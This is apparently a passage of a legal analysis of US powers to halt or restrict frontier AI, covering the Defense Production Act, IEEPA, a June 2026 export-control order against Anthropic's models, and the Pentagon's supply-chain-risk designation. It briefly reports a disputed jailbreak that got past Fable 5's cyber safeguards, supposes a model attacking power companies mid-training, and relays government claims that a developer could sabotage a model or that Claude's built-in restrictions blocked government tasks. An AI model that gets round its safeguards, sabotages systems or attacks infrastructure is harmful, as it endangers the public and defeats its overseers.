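*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January that the administration was about to begin enforcing the requirement. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before any court had ruled on the reporting duty.

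Critics objected that Congress wrote the DPA to deal with shortages, not to supervise the safety of new products. That objection is weak for reports on chips, computing clusters and security, since the government cannot judge the country's capacity to build military AI without knowing who has the computing power. It is stronger for tests of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, which have little to do with industrial capacity. The government could answer that the military needs to know how a model behaves before depending on it. A future president could probably restore most of the reporting requirement, and could ask for notice before a large training run begins. But Title VII would not let the government stop a dangerous training run that a company had truthfully reported.

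### An act that expires on December 11

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed those provisions for short periods. After they lapsed in October and November 2025, Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, and then extended them to September 30. A stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) extended them again, to December 11, 2026. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 before Trump signed it in early September.

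As of early December, the Act was therefore still in force but due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet replaced the spending law. Legislators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and its sponsors could easily include another DPA extension. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

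The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions never expire, including the liability shield, the government's power to review foreign investments, and a procedure for voluntary agreements among companies. That procedure might be the DPA's most practical contribution to a pause, because competing developers that agreed to stop training at the same time could otherwise face an antitrust lawsuit. If the president found conditions that might directly threaten national defense, he could approve an agreement among them, and companies that followed it would have a defense to antitrust claims. Joining would be voluntary, however, so a developer that refused could keep training.

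### IEEPA and the need for a foreign connection

IEEPA is the legal basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes mainly from abroad. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, whereas the DPA does not explicitly grant a power to "prohibit."

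A president could describe AI as a foreign threat by pointing to spies who steal model weights or to foreign governments that use American models for cyberattacks, and judges seldom second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency. The link to foreign property would be harder to establish for an American company training its own model on its own chips. Courts do read IEEPA's phrase "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the Treasury Department freeze an Illinois charity's money because foreigners were meant to benefit from it. The government might argue that a developer's foreign investors or customers have a similar interest in its models. But investors do not ordinarily own a company's equipment, and foreigners who might someday use a model have even less of a claim to it. The argument would work better against a training run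 that a foreign government had paid for.

IEEPA is more useful for controlling what foreigners can do with American technology. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Biden's 2023 order also used IEEPA, directing the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that might assist cyberattacks. Such a rule would cover only foreign customers, so it would give the government no information about an American developer's own training runs.

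The Berman Amendment to IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1988 and expanded in 1994, bars the president from using the act to restrict, directly or indirectly, imports or exports of information or "informational materials" in any format, such as books, films, photographs and news feeds. In 2020, President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, and the government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not the videos. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., blocked a ban on new downloads because it would indirectly restrict the exchange of informational materials. A Pennsylvania federal court reached a similar conclusion in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by people who made videos for the app. The government gained the power to ban TikTok only when Congress passed a new law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

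A developer could argue that published weights qualify as informational materials because they are a data file, or that a chatbot's answers qualify because people read them. A June 2026 lawsuit over access to Anthropic's models has already raised the argument, and the Harvard Law Review considers it plausible. The government could respond that Treasury's regulations generally exempt only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, while a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. It could also cite the amendment's exceptions, including one for items under certain export controls that serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. The timing argument would be stronger for answers than for weights, since a finished model exists before anyone downloads it.

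IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement and the Berman Amendment leave the president little room to pause AI development under the statute. The amendment protects the import and export of information, so it would not stop the president from banning a training run. But a domestic run often lacks the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. Releasing the model abroad supplies that interest and also raises the question of whether the amendment protects the release.

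### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026.

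Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that "regulate" does not normally include the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine actions a president can take toward imports, and raising revenue is not one of them. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it usually does so explicitly and with careful limits. The government had argued that a tariff falls between compelling a transaction and prohibiting it, both of which IEEPA allows. Roberts answered that a tariff is different in kind because it takes money from domestic importers.

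The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, stressing the enormous stakes and that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years. They rejected any exception for emergency statutes and thought the doctrine applied despite the case's link to foreign affairs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. Lawfare describes this as a three-way split over how the doctrine applied to IEEPA, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

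The holding would not defeat a pause, since a ban on training raises no revenue and prohibition is one of IEEPA's listed powers. The reasoning would still help a developer. Roberts described those powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, which does not describe a company training a model in Texas for its own use. The three justices who applied the doctrine would probably also object to an unprecedented power over a major industry. Kagan's group could reject the pause by enforcing IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement. A developer might win five or six votes even if the justices again disagreed about the doctrine.

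The case also shows how long a president can benefit from an order that turns out to be unlawful. According to The Regulatory Review, the government collected more than $200 billion while the tariffs were in effect. The government can refund tariffs but cannot restore the months a developer loses to an unlawful pause.

### Communications networks and declared emergencies

Section 706 of the Communications Act, which Congress expanded after the attack on Pearl Harbor, lets the president close or take control of communications facilities. The president can act against radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, but can act against wired networks, which carry nearly all data center traffic, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government must pay just compensation for any facility it uses or controls.

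Under a threat of war, the president might use section 706 to disconnect a data center from the internet. That could stop outsiders from using a model and keep the model from attacking other computers. It could also interrupt a training run spread across several sites, but it would not stop training inside a single building, where the chips communicate over the developer's own cables. The president also could not treat the chips as radio transmitters merely because they give off radio noise, since the section covers such devices only if someone could navigate by their signals from more than five miles away.

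Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency must identify the statutes he plans to use, and he gains only the powers over private companies that those statutes contain. Mark and Scher suggest that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but this is plausible only if a particular statute covers the restriction.

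The National Emergencies Act has proved a weak check on presidents. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the 1979 Iran emergency for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency with a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. Title I of the DPA does not even require an emergency declaration.

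### Stopping a run in progress

The powers differ in what they could do to an American developer in the middle of a training run.

| Power | Main condition | Most it could plausibly support |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | A defense need that the company can meet | A delay, by filling the cluster with military work |
| DPA allocation | A shortage that affects national defense | A short halt, if the chips go to defense work |
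| DPA incentives | Available funds and a willing company | Neither a halt nor mandatory reports |
| DPA information gathering | A link to defense industry or to administering the Act | Reports and inspections |
| IEEPA | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | A halt to a foreign-backed run, or reports on foreign customers |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, a war or threat of war | Disconnection, but not a halt to training in one building |
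| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration | Nothing without another statute |

None of these powers clearly covers an American-owned model that starts attacking power companies while it is being trained on chips the military does not need. A president would probably order a shutdown anyway and claim constitutional authority. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the blockade of Southern ports that President Abraham Lincoln had ordered before Congress approved it. The majority reasoned that a president must meet an attack without waiting for legislation. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman in *Youngstown*, also thought presidents have some power to act in a grave emergency when Congress has not prescribed a procedure.

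A court might accept that argument for an order that lasted a few days and applied only to the attacking system. The case for inherent power would weaken once Congress had time to vote, and it would be much weaker for a general pause based on what future models might do.

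## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used the export-control statute to require Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two frontier models already in use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The US government had never before forced a released frontier model offline. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, and access began returning the next day.

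### Eighteen days of controls

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. It had been available for only a few days when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

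Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties. A willful violation of the export statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The export rules do not count citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so an Anthropic engineer with a green card could keep working with the models, but a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not.

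On June 26 Lutnick dropped the requirement for certain "trusted partners" using Mythos 5, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove. Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms resemble the conditions of a release license, although Congress had not created such a license.

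### The dispute over the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model. Lutnick's letter did not mention one, but both sides later treated a jailbreak of Fable 5 as the reason for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

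Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that outside testers and government experts had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule allowing recalls over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

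The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a demonstration can turn up only minor flaws and still give officials reason to fear that a more determined attacker would find serious ones. But Commerce gave no technical findings in its letter, and Anthropic had a financial interest in calling the problem small. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

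Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pressed Lutnick on the same gap on June 18. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models with similar abilities remained on the market, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. A licensing statute would normally set the testing standard and the conditions for access before anyone applied.

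### The provisions in Lutnick's letter

Commerce's power over civilian exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before the 1940s, the United States mostly restricted exports during wars and emergencies, as the D.C. Circuit (2022) recounted in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce*. The 2018 act applies at all times and, unlike IEEPA, does not require the president to declare an emergency first. It covers goods, software and "technology," which means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item.

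Commerce usually controls exports by publishing lists of items and destinations. To act faster, it can send a company an is-informed letter, which requires that company alone to get a license for a stated item. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, named no buyer and covered most of the world's population.

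Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a license for "specific" exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The government could argue that a spy can open an account from anywhere under a false name, so only a worldwide rule would work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Restricting anonymous accounts and users in the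 listed countries would have fit the regulation much better.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license, which appears to be what Lutnick's letter did. But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process for Mythos and Fable. If it had not, the government would have to argue that Congress allowed interim controls so that officials could act before the process ended. The word "interim" supports that argument, but the provision's reference to technology already identified weakens it.

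President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Rozenshtein dates the rescission to Trump's return to office in January, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, but on any of these accounts the category was out of use a year before the letter. Its absence does not by itself make the order unlawful, because section 744.22 applies to any item under Commerce's jurisdiction, listed or not. But without the category, developers had no published rule specifying which models the government considered dangerous enough to control.

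### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

Sending a copy of a model's weights to a server in Toronto would be an export in the ordinary sense. The 2018 act also covers deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. If the weights of Mythos 5 are controlled technology, letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco work on them is probably a deemed export.

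A customer, by contrast, receives answers but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the department's website, that treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. The firm also notes that Commerce had never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

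The Harvard Law Review blog reaches a similar conclusion from the rules on releases. Commerce explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The blog argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, the possibility of learning something about a model by questioning it should not count as a release either.

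The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. A company that collects millions of answers may gain much of the original model's ability without seeing its weights. That is a good reason to limit bulk use by foreign laboratories, but it does little to explain why a Canadian lawyer who asks for help with a contract has received the technology behind the model.

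Rozenshtein also considers a theory under which some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Export rules cover certain tools for breaking into computers, along with information needed to develop or use them. If Fable 5 gave a user in Moscow that kind of information, Anthropic might have exported it, whether or not it had exported the model. The Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and that an answer nobody has yet requested is only potential access. Even under Rozenshtein's theory, a ban on all foreign use also depends on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, so the facts of the jailbreak would help decide the legal question.

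Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework plausible and its facts murky, while the Harvard Law Review called its legal basis novel and uncertain. Both nonetheless think export law covers access to the weights and doubt that ordinary remote use is an export. They differ mainly over how far concern that the models might give dangerous answers could justify the rest of the order.

The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available. That exemption would help an open-weight developer more, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but Anthropic had not given any of them a copy of the model.

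The following table applies these arguments to several situations, assuming that a court accepts a model's weights as controlled technology.

| Situation | What the foreign national receives | Case for requiring an export license |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to a data center abroad | The whole model | Strong |
| A foreign engineer works on the weights in California | Access to the technology itself | Strong |
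| A foreign laboratory collects millions of answers | Material for training a rival model | Arguable |
| A user abroad obtains instructions for a controlled hacking tool | Information that may itself be controlled | Arguable for that answer |
| A user abroad asks for a summary of a contract | Ordinary text | Weak |
| American staff train a model in Texas | Nothing | None |

### The Remote Access Security Act

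On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369–22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give Commerce clearer power over remote use by letting it regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet if the secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's page on the bill.

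Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not lawfully buy. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Republican Mike Lawler of New York, said that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. Democrat Gabe Amo of Rhode Island said that current law did not "explicitly cover" it. Anthropic or a customer could quote both men against the government. But a court might give their statements little weight, because members of one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. Commerce's own opinions are better evidence against the order, since they show how the department read its rules before it wanted a different result.

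The bill would make a future order easier to defend, and it might reach further than some supporters said. One of them, Republican Michael Baumgartner of Washington, described its targets as people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text covers any "foreign person" and lists no countries. The bill applies only to items already within Commerce's jurisdiction, however, so a developer could still argue that a complete AI model is not such an item.

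### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, HSF Kramer reports. The AI company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the order instead. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asking the court to cancel the order and saying it would seek a preliminary injunction.

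Legion probably had standing. Unlike the users in *Murthy*, it could point to a formal order that directly barred its Canadian developers from using the models. Its claim for its American staff was a little weaker, because Anthropic had cut them off only to comply with a rule about foreigners. But that cutoff was a fairly predictable result of the order, since it was Anthropic's only practical way to comply, and a ruling against Commerce would have let Anthropic restore the service.

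Legion LegalTech alleged that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also made a speech argument based on the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review treats that amendment as a limit on IEEPA that the export rules lack. But the Export Control Reform Act generally bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA's exemptions protect, so Legion could invoke the amendment, subject to its limits, even though Lutnick had not cited IEEPA.

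### How far courts can review an export order

Congress made these orders unusually hard to challenge. Section 4821(a) of the 2018 act exempts most of Commerce's export functions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Commerce therefore did not have to seek public comment before it wrote to Anthropic, and a court could not set the letter aside under the APA for lacking a reasoned explanation. Legion could argue that the exemption does not cover an order that the export statute does not authorize. But if courts accepted that argument, they would have to decide nearly every export dispute before knowing whether the exemption applied.

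A plaintiff can still claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal power, but courts rarely accept such claims. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similarly strict test to the export statute in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Because of alleged forced labor, Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The company argued that the statute did not allow a listing for that reason, but the court refused to suspend the listing.

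This standard could have decided Legion's case. Under ordinary review, a judge would have looked for the best reading of "export," and Legion would have had a good chance. Under *ultra vires* review, Legion had to show that Commerce had violated a clear prohibition. The statute does not say that remote use can never be an export, so Legion could have had the better interpretation and still lost. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment on the Entity List, had already criticized Commerce's decisions for secrecy, long delays and limited judicial review.

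Constitutional claims are different because Congress must be clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had fired a gay employee under a law that let its director dismiss anyone when he thought it advisable. The Supreme Court held that the employee could not challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act but could bring constitutional claims, because the law did not clearly bar them. Section 4821(a) does not mention constitutional claims. The federal court in Washington took the same approach in *Karn*, an encryption export case. It refused to review the government's classification of the disk but decided the First and Fifth Amendment claims.

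A plaintiff would do better to sue Lutnick than the United States, because the exemption also covers the part of the Administrative Procedure Act in which the government consents to lawsuits. Under *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (Supreme Court, 1949), courts can order an official to stop acting unconstitutionally even without that consent.

Anthropic would have had the best due process claim, because the D.C. Circuit recognized a right to see and answer unclassified evidence in *Ralls*. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific explanation and that it had received only a verbal account of the evidence. The government would have replied that officials had spent hours talking to the company and that a cyber threat could not wait. A judge would have needed to know what officials told Anthropic before 5:21 p.m., a question the House members also asked.

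The best speech claim might have belonged to someone who did not sue, such as a French graduate student in Boston. The Supreme Court has long protected the speech of foreigners living in the United States, although it held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. If a court accepted that a model's answers are speech that the student has a right to read, it would have to ask why the government could cut off her access "until further notice" without publishing a standard for restoring it. The order's defenders would answer that it regulated a hacking tool rather than ideas.

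Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The withdrawal removed the immediate need for an injunction and gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot. Legion had a reasonable reply in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government took a man off its No Fly List and then asked the courts to dismiss his lawsuit. The Supreme Court let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restoring the controls. But Legion would have had to pursue the case after regaining the service it had sued to recover, and the withdrawal left the meaning of "export" unsettled.

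### Voluntary review before release

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set out a much gentler policy. The Federal Register published it on June 5. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

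That disclaimer would not have helped Anthropic in court. It limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Critics said the June 12 controls amounted to licensing anyway, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Their criticism had some merit for public releases, since Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to its foreign users again until Lutnick approved.

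Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still received the letter, so taking part in a voluntary review does not protect a developer from export controls. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is truly voluntary when officials can impose such controls within hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part, but declining looked riskier after June than before.

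Neither the June letter nor its withdrawal created a general rule on models or weights. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish one through a temporary control category for items not yet on its lists. Such a rule could define dangerous abilities in technical terms and apply to every developer. That would address the House members' complaint about standards, but it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

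### What export law cannot stop

Export law gives the government considerable power over who receives a model, but almost none over an American company that trains one in the United States. If citizens and permanent residents train a model on the company's own chips in Texas and keep the weights there, nobody has exported anything. Lutnick's letter also mentioned "in-country" transfers, which in export law are changes of user or use within a foreign country, not within the United States.

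Controls on foreign employees could slow a training run. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers were foreign persons under the export rules, the laboratory would have to keep them away from the controlled technology, which would disrupt its work, but the other 700 could lawfully continue the run.

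The order affected American users only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, and that may change. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that could check nationality reliably would obey a similar order by blocking foreign users and would keep its models online in the United States.

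## Restrictions aimed at a single company

The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, a regulator may ask a developer to delay a model, and Congress may pass a law that affects only a few firms. But the First Amendment bars officials from using such powers to punish a company for its speech or to threaten it into silence. Article I also bars Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial. These limits matter for frontier AI because only a few companies build the models, and they often argue publicly with the government about AI policy.

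Anthropic tested the rule against retaliation in 2026. By late September, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The military began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

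On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He said that if it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its employees "Leftwing nut jobs." About an hour later, Hegseth announced in a post that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense. In the same post, he condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling."

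Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes. Legal challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic sued both there and in federal district court in San Francisco. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because she found that the important facts were undisputed.

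To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been publicly debating how the government should use frontier AI. The government did not dispute that its actions could discourage speech. Lin relied on the social media posts and a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael as evidence of motive. The memo was the only analysis behind the designation. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

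The government's main defense was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin found that hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

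The record also lacked evidence of how Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, as Michael had warned it could. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. At a July 30 hearing, its lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But that describes every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. The only remaining difference was that officials said they did not trust Anthropic.

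Lin also found that Hegseth had violated the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. Lawfare similarly calls the statute's language "espionage verbs." Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. The Pentagon's regulations required its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin also found a due process violation, because the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and barred it from federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond.

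Some of Anthropic's claims failed. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the ban, such as the Social Security Administration. She also rejected one statutory claim against five other agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate theory of viewpoint discrimination.

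Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through normal procedures. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) blames the government's trouble on flimsy security allegations and officials' public attacks on the company. Those attacks certainly hurt the government, but Michael's memo may have hurt it more, because it listed Anthropic's public criticism among the official reasons for the designation.

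### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

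The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. His reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, relied on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term.

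Katsas also thought the security concern was real. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Lin gave such incidents much less weight. She described one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

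The two decisions conflict more on motive than on the statutes. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, might "manipulate" a system, and it lets the government delay notice in urgent cases. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to defense contractors.

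Each judge's account of the motive fits part of the record better than the other's. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract term, which supports Katsas's account. But a contract dispute does not explain why Michael cited hostile press coverage, or why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. The evidence of retaliation is stronger for the broader measures than for the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude.

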